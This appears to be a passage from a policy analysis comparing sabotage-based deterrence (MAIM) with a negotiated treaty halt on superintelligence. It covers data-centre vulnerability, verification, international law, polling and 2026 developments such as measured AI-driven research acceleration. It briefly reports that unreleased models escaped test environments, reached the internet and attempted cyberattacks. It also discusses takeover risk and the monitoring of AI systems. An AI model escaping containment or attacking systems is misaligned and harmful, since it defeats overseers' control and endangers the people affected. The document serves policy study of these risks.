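A government that correctly identifies a recursion still has to disrupt it. Large data centres are exposed because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A single H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Its transmission lines and cooling systems are visible from space.

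Concentrating chips at one site increases this exposure, and a builder can reduce it by spreading them out. A project with 100,000 H100s might need 117 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. If all the chips are at one site, a single successful attack stops the project. If they are split equally among ten sites, losing one at the beginning delays completion by only 13 days, and a rival would have to disable nine to make the work take more than three years. This assumes that the sites can train a model together without losing speed, which is still difficult because the chips must exchange data.

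The draft treaty's ban on research into training across scattered sites would therefore also help keep data centres vulnerable to sabotage. Under MAIM, companies could keep improving this kind of training, which weakens the threat, possibly for purely commercial reasons such as using electricity wherever it is available.

Backups limit the damage from attacks that corrupt a model. A developer that keeps daily copies and discovers the interference after ten days loses about ten days of work. Malicious code also spreads unevenly across chips with different designs and owners, and MIRI expects operators to turn off the power before the code reaches most of the hardware.

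Destroying the chips causes a longer delay, but the builder still has the model's weights and its researchers' knowledge. During recursive self-improvement, that knowledge would include whatever the AI systems had discovered before the attack. The second attempt could need fewer chips than the first and be easier to hide. This makes an early attack considerably more useful than a late one, even if both do the same physical damage.

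A builder could also put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long, so a site that normally takes two years would take six to ten, and a rival would have years to notice the excavation. The estimate is a good argument against moving the largest projects underground in a hurry, but it applies less to a site of 1,600 chips, which might fit into an existing tunnel or bunker. Rock protects chips only from bombs. The site would still depend on electricity and cooling, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in.

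Better computer security may weaken MAIM sooner than physical hardening of data centers does, because the measures that protect a company's models from thieves also keep out spies and saboteurs. A rival that could no longer get in would lose both the ability to attack covertly and the evidence it needs to justify stronger attacks.

### Shared machinery for both regimes

MIRI and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, disagree about how well threats would work, but both expect stable deterrence to require verification. The technical studies largely support them on this point. To distinguish an intelligence recursion from a commercial service, governments would need to know where the large clusters are, who controls new chips, and what the chips are doing. A treaty organisation would need the same register of clusters and chips, the same cameras, and mostly the same specialists.

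MAIM and a halt would still require different monitoring. MAIM could exempt a university cluster of 100 chips as long as nobody could run a dangerous recursion on it, and it would not require investigators to ask human researchers about their ideas, so it would avoid the part of a halt that is hardest to verify. But its inspectors would have to monitor what AI systems write and plan, since an autonomous research project might use only models that a company was already allowed to run.

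A halt that began early enough could avoid most of that work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence on their own, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. By June 2026, Scher had come to expect that AI would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors enforcing a halt would then also have to monitor the use of existing models. As governments wait, the two inspection systems will become more alike and harder to build.

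States would be less willing to admit inspectors under MAIM than under a negotiated pause, even if both used the same verification methods. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is harmless also learns where it is and how to disable it. Under MAIM, the host would be giving this information to a rival that claims the right to attack on its own judgement. Governments would probably want an agreement that protects sites that pass inspection from sabotage and sets out a procedure for disputes.

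Scher and colleagues mention a further option, in which American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's declared clusters so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. In a milder version, the chips would need licences that several countries had to keep renewing. The draft treaty leaves both options out of its main text. Either would let a government stop a known project faster and less violently than hacking or missiles would, but the government would have to give its rival the same power over its own data centres, and neither would affect hidden chips.

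## Law, consent and public opinion

A government that could find and disable a rival's AI project might still have no right to do so. The legitimacy of sabotage or a halt depends on whether it is lawful, whether those it binds have agreed to it, and whether the public and other governments accept it. These conditions are easy to confuse, but an act can meet one and fail another. For example, an air raid can be popular but illegal, and two great powers can sign a treaty that everyone else resents.

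### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. A state may use force with the consent of the country where it acts, or with the authorisation of the Security Council. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but defensive force must be necessary and proportionate.

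Lawyers have long disagreed about how early self-defence may begin. On the strictest reading, the attack must already have started. Many governments and scholars also accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, and some count an attack as imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. Few accept preventive force against a danger that might develop later. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Osirak in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter.

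MAIM's proponents have used the language of both doctrines. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "preventive sabotage", while *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for general readers, uses "preemptive sabotage". "Preventive" is probably more accurate, because a recursion is not itself an attack, and even if it succeeded, the builder would still have to decide to use the result against someone.

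The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which summarises a 2024 book chapter by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to train AI. Corn and Jensen, who had ordinary AI development in mind, conclude that China's work is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. If a rival began recursive self-improvement, a state's lawyer could argue that the resulting superintelligence might suddenly disarm the state, so this was its last chance to defend itself. But that argument normally requires evidence that the rival intends to attack, and the rival would probably claim a peaceful purpose, such as curing diseases.

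Self-defence applies even less well if the danger is a loss of control, because an accident is not an armed attack. Under international law, a state can separately plead necessity if it has no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Most lawyers think this plea cannot excuse the use of force, though it might excuse a milder cyber operation.

MAIM could break the law before anyone attacks, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also covers threats. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A nuclear power can say that it threatens only to retaliate, whereas a state following MAIM threatens to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladders common knowledge, but openly promising to fire missiles in response to a recursion might itself violate the Charter.

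### From espionage to missiles

The law is more permissive, and less certain, about acts that fall short of force. No general rule of international law forbids peacetime espionage, although countries punish the foreign spies they catch. Corn and Jensen similarly argue that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and that its legality depends on its purpose and effects. They think that corrupting an AI system's training data would probably not count as force. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed machinery, but Corn and Jensen note that no state had said so.

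The main obstacle to mild sabotage is the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another in matters the other has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the outcome the saboteur intends. Corrupting data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that is China's to make.

Sabotage is harder to justify legally when it is meant to deter, as it is under MAIM. Hackers who quietly spoil a training run to keep a rival from pulling ahead might stay within the law. But early sabotage under MAIM is supposed to show the builder that it has gone too far and make it change course, which is much closer to coercion.

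France holds that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without coercing it, but Britain has denied that international law contains such a rule.

| Step on MAIM's ladder | Is it a use of force? | Likely legal position where no treaty limits AI |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No | No general prohibition, though a crime under the target's own law |
| Covert corruption of a model's training | Probably not | Possibly lawful, but not if it is coercive; some governments would also call it a breach of sovereignty |
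| Open cyberattack on power or cooling | Probably, if it destroys equipment or injures people | Unlawful if it amounts to force and self-defence does not apply; lesser disruption may be unlawful intervention |
| Missile strike on a data centre | Yes | Unlawful without a valid claim of self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
| Attack on targets unrelated to AI | Yes, if it is military | As for a missile strike, and harder to defend as necessary and proportionate |

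A missile strike would probably also count as an armed attack on the builder, which could then lawfully use force in return. Even a state with a good claim of self-defence must follow the laws of war, which allow attacks only on military objectives and forbid excessive harm to civilians. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also handle payments and hospital records, as the 2026 outages in the Gulf showed.

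### Who is the aggressor?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), the RAND critics of MAIM, called the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics mistake self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rival is only trying to preserve some balance of power. They describe the threat of sabotage as potentially proportionate, and argue that other states could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war.

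The reply is persuasive as a moral argument, because if superintelligence would make a state helpless, it makes little sense to ask that state to wait until then. But the reply goes too far as a statement of existing law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists armed acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, and training an AI model does not resemble any of them.

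Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt. Customary law can change, but only if states generally come to accept this kind of sabotage as lawful, and the first states to carry out such attacks would be acting before that had happened.

The two sides' descriptions are less opposed than they sound, because self-defence is often coercive. They disagree about whether a state may decide for itself that a rival's project is a bid for dominance. A foreign government can see a weapon in a cluster of chips that its owner considers a business. Any right to sabotage would also be mutual. If the United States claimed it against China, it would have to concede that China could attack an American project on evidence that only Chinese officials had seen. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts this in principle, but American politicians might find it hard to accept after an attack.

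### The force behind a negotiated halt

Supporters of a halt have also openly said that it would need force. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky (2023) called for governments to shut down all large training runs and cap the computing power anyone could use, with no exceptions for armed forces. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

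On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the article defended enforceable international treaties. Another objected that Yudkowsky's proposal went well beyond this, since it meant attacking countries whether or not they had signed.

The draft treaty of November 2025 keeps this feature and adds safeguards. Scher and colleagues base its Protective Actions on Article 51 and write that defence against superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They may not use an attack to annex territory or change a government. They must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", subject to the needs of the mission.

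An agreement would give its members much firmer legal grounds for covertly disrupting another member's forbidden training run. Training above the limit would become a wrongful act, and other members could respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. Corn and Jensen found that this justification is mostly unavailable today, because developing AI does not usually violate another country's rights.

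Under the draft, members would also consent to monitoring by one another's satellites, signals intelligence and cyber capabilities, and promise not to interfere with it or hide their work from it. With published limits, a builder would know in advance what it may not do. Inspection would give an accuser evidence it could show other governments, which is often impossible with secret intelligence.

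It is less clear whether consent would make it lawful for members to bomb one another. They would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can consent to an attack years in advance and remain bound after changing its mind.

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that never signed it. The United States and China could not expand their right of self-defence against such a state by making an agreement with each other. If they bombed its data centre, they would need the same legal justification as a government carrying out a strike under MAIM. More governments would probably tolerate the attack, because the two countries would be applying a published limit that they themselves obeyed. But the target would have had no more say in the rule than under MAIM.

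The Security Council could close this gap. It can impose obligations on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It can also authorise force. Such decisions need the votes of nine of its fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the United States and China proposed a worldwide prohibition, they would need Russia, Britain and France not to veto it. MAIM could hardly gain the Council's approval, because its main targets are the United States and China, and either would veto a resolution that authorised an attack on its own project.

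The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that a state obtained through an unlawful threat of force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to help states demand inspections, but a government that admitted inspectors under such a threat might later deny that the agreement bound it. The convention does not extend this rule to economic pressure, such as the sanctions that Scher and colleagues would use if necessary to bring reluctant states into their treaty.

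### What other countries could expect

Countries other than the United States and China could not ignore either regime. MAIM would leave them free to develop AI until a stronger state felt threatened, after which their safety would depend on their allies or their ability to retaliate. Those with capable hackers or missiles could make threats of their own. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Most countries have no such options and would have to accept whatever the leading powers built. Those that host American or Chinese data centres could also be attacked in a dispute between other states.

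Under the draft treaty, smaller states would get protection from superintelligence and supervised access to AI chips, and those that stayed out would lose that access. Scher and colleagues have a practical reason to include everyone, since they estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Smaller states would not have equal authority, however:

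- The technical body would give all its information to the United States and China, with no corresponding guarantee for other members.
- American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other member countries and could place auditors in high-risk organisations.
- Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Executive Council would decide.
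- The Council would also judge whether a member had misused force. Because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, since it recognises five countries as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Even so, it has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. The AI draft is fairer in one way, because the two strongest countries would face the same training limits as everyone else. Smaller states might accept unequal voting more readily if the great powers were giving up the most.

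### What the public has endorsed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

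The statement is narrower than the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted shortly afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* says the signatories wanted controllable AI tools for fields such as health and energy, and were not asking to slow AI development. MAIM's supporters also want to hold back superintelligence while work on useful AI continues. But under the statement, resuming work on superintelligence would depend on science and public support, whereas under MAIM a builder could resume as soon as its rivals could no longer stop it.

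Surveys show widespread concern, but support for a halt depends heavily on the question asked. The institute released its own poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), with the statement. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters to choose between competing policies. Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, published *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

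In another poll, by Data for Progress, 68% of US voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. It has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

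| Source | Americans surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | When should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% said never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute | Same | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
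| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters, published September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar proposal | 68% in favour, 25% against |

The 64% who wanted a pause and the 21% who chose a ban were answering questions with different alternatives, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The AI Policy Institute's "standards" option promised measures to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, so a voter who feared those dangers could choose it and feel protected. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The Future of Life Institute's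 first question combined two views. According to Transformer, 30% wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it once it was proven safe.

Together, the results suggest that most Americans want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, but far fewer want to stop all progress when strict rules are an option. Later polls fit this reading. In a September 2026 survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that same month that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a study reported in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), more than half of voters opposed companies building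 superintelligent AI.

A majority of voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This supports the case for a negotiated halt, since a treaty would require the United States to give up much of that lead. But stricter rules in general are easier to endorse than Chinese inspectors in American data centres or a Beijing veto over an American company's training run.

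These results do not show whether Americans would support bombing a foreign data centre or tolerate a foreign attack on one of their own. They also cover only the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* points to similar concern in Britain, but a halt would need China's agreement, and American polls cannot show what Chinese citizens would accept.

An American president could order covert sabotage without asking the public, whereas a formal treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. This makes it easier to start threatening sabotage than to conclude a treaty. Voters could debate the treaty's inspections and use of force before it took effect, but they might learn of the sabotage only after a rival had retaliated.

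## Whether frontier development has slowed since 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described the strategic situation of the leading AI powers. Events since then provide a first check on that claim. Rapid progress would show that the threat of sabotage has not stopped frontier development in general, as a negotiated halt would. It would not by itself refute the claim, because MAIM permits rapid progress short of an intelligence recursion. The pace also determines how soon somebody will be able to cross the red line.

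### Faster progress with help from AI

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

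The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and results on these may not carry over to less well-defined work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the argument.

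Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale, suggests the same. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by an OpenAI model. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. OpenAI's next model roughly matched the new record within days.

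These figures don't look like a halt, or even a slowdown. They also illustrate how little a rival can see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased Anthropic models. A foreign government without spies in the company would have seen only the public models.

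### The distance to the red line

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, because they have to account for all of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

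Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for some doubt about AI's contribution, Cotra estimates that algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour needed today may be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

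This result depends heavily on METR's central estimate. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 follows if computing power supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress. With the same assumption, and with AI responsible for all of the acceleration, other values in METR's range give very different answers, even before the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

| Overall progress compared with before | Improvement in algorithms | Speed-up of researchers' work |
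|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15–1.2 times | 1.3–1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6–9 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.9–4.8 times | 15–23 times |

Even a tenfold speed-up of researchers is not a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since people still direct the work. In a December 2026 note on American technology controls, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the research firm describes AI's role in building its successors as a spectrum and judges that the fully autonomous end is "not yet possible but may be nearing". Current models still have obvious gaps. Epoch AI gave six of them, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

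Some forecasts nevertheless put the red line close. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend holds, Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, interview, *Paul Christiano*).

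*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two claims that these forecasts combine. Davidson now thinks AI will automate AI research considerably sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still slow a recursion later. That would give a rival more time to interrupt it, as MAIM's proponents expect.

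Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause. The company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects such progress. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

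People with deep access to one company's data could not easily agree on when the company had crossed a line it had written down in advance. A rival government would have to judge when a developer had crossed a vaguer line, and with much less information. No foreign government is on record as having responded with a threat when Anthropic announced in a public filing that AI was about to accelerate the company's research dramatically.

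### Talk of strikes

On the public record, no government has accused another of sabotaging a frontier AI project or officially threatened to sabotage one. The attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Iran in 2026 were part of a war that had other causes. The public record is only weak evidence that no sabotage has happened, since MAIM's first steps are covert. It is better evidence that no threats have been made, because a threat has to be heard to deter anyone.

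*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, urges the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who served on President Obama's national security staff, wants officials to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options. If China made a surprise breakthrough, these would include strikes on the data centres that train and run its AGI, possibly before the system was finished. Officials would have to decide which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war.

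Unlike MAIM, Stokes's proposal is triggered by AGI rather than a recursion, and it aims to keep China from reaching AGI first without asking the United States to hold back. The threat would give China little reason for restraint, because an American company could still build AGI. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI, which would be impossible if American missiles had destroyed it.

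The report's other arguments weaken the case for drastic action. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. He also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor observable. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

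William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that attacking data centres for what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), listed the proposal as a potential hazard.

Stokes, a former White House official, speaks for himself and not for the US government. His proposal is probably most useful as evidence because it is so modest. It recommends that agencies start asking what intelligence would justify an attack, so the agencies may not have settled the question, and China can hardly know the answer. Classified plans could exist, but they would not deter China unless someone told it about them.

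Before the autumn's diplomacy, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). The account does not speak officially for the government, but if its view is common in Beijing, Chinese leaders may see an American warning about superintelligence as an excuse to keep China behind.

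### Slowdowns that companies chose

Companies have been more willing than governments to talk about slowing down. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace. Their calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from isolated test environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Of all the measures, this wait comes closest to MAIM's red line, because it briefly interrupts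 the loop in which each model helps build the next.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or only about 5% to 7% of a 42-day delay. The estimate comes from a model, not measurement, but a small effect is unsurprising when experiments continue during the delay and competitors do not have to wait.

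Anthropic's decision falls well short of a halt by the earlier test. It stops one training run at one company for a matter of weeks, and the company decides when to resume. It does show that a developer can hold back briefly without a treaty or a foreign ultimatum.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal on the same day, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The suggested metric is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

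Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks rather than by predicting text. Developers would move to whatever the limit did not cover, as the naval powers did when they turned from battleships to cruisers. The proposal would bind only the companies that accepted it, and it has none of the inspectors or penalties a treaty could provide.

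Part of the difficulty is that "pacing" has no agreed meaning. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) uses it to mean choosing a speed of progress, faster when security and society's defences are adequate and slower when they are not. A pause, by contrast, stops progress and later resumes it. Leicht supports pacing but complains that nobody has worked out how to do it. Without a defined speed, a rival cannot tell whether a company is complying.

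The fear of foreign interference in this debate is mostly a fear of theft. Christiano argues in Patel's interview that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and competition would then keep the American companies from slowing down, even if their models began to misbehave. Like MAIM, this argument bases restraint on a rival's capabilities. However, the restraint would end once security was good enough to keep the rival out, and by then the rival would also have lost its means of covert sabotage. Anthropic's delay for security has the same drawback for MAIM.

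The people who proposed MAIM have not endorsed a general halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* called a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan". An online critique, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, contrasts those words with what it sees as a programme for a "hot war". In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja still presented deterrence as the best option available. Axios reported that Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge in November 2026. That view concerns who should hold power, and a company could share it while developing AI as fast as it can.

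### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments resumed AI diplomacy in 2026 after what Thorbecke describes as a two-year halt in official talks on AI safety. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

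The two governments described the result differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers throughout to artificial intelligence and to an exchange of views on its risks and benefits. If the new term covers all AI, it could not mark the boundary that a treaty or a red line would need, though adopting it might suggest that both leaders take extreme AI seriously.

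Neither side announced a limit on training or an inspection system, or named an activity that would provoke a response. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". Mills also reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation unchanged, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

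The incident channel could be useful under either regime. If a Chinese data centre failed in suspicious circumstances, officials could ask Washington about it before retaliating, and an American company whose model had escaped could warn China that the resulting cyberattack was not deliberate. But a saboteur would have good reason to lie, and a channel for reporting accidents does not give anyone the right to inspect a data centre. As a step towards a negotiated halt, the agreement resembles transparency, the first and easiest of the stages that Scher and colleagues propose.

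### Economic pressure in place of sabotage

A government that wants more than talks could threaten "throttling" instead of an attack. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard is harder to persuade than the leader, gives some support to the claim about China.

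Economic pressure has several advantages over sabotage. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so the threat is credible. Officials can apply pressure gradually and withdraw it if China complies, but they can't undo a missile strike. Economic pressure is also far less likely to start a war between nuclear powers.

Shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi again in November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that, by Rhodium Group's account, was the administration's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term. It closed a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented American computing power in overseas data centres. It also added licence requirements for five countries from which chips were likely to reach China. Rhodium estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two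 policies:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows strongly | Gap in 2030 if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rented computing power | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

In 2027 the choice between strict controls and the lenient policy makes a large difference, so American leverage would be considerable. By 2030 China's own chip production matters at least as much. If that production is strong, the gap under strict controls is no wider than it would be under the lenient policy with weak production. American leverage is therefore temporary, and using it may make it end sooner. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls would speed up China's efforts to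 do without American chips.

The controls would also have to be conditional to work as Goldstein and Salib intend. If the United States restricts China's computing power whatever China does, China gains nothing by agreeing to a slower pace. Rhodium reports that Anthropic and many of those who favour a hard line on technology want tighter controls to protect the American lead, and that the case for slowing American development depends on slowing China in parallel. Such controls would make it easier for the United States to slow down, but an agreement would also require Washington to offer to relax some of them and Beijing to believe the offer.

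This pressure could slow Chinese AI, but it doesn't limit the American companies at the frontier, where a recursion is most likely to begin. China could retaliate in other areas of trade, and Rhodium expects fear of this to keep Washington from fully committing to either policy. Thorbecke would rather keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that existential risks do not become bargaining chips. Goldstein and Salib's approach links the two, which may confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment.

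### Three readings of the record

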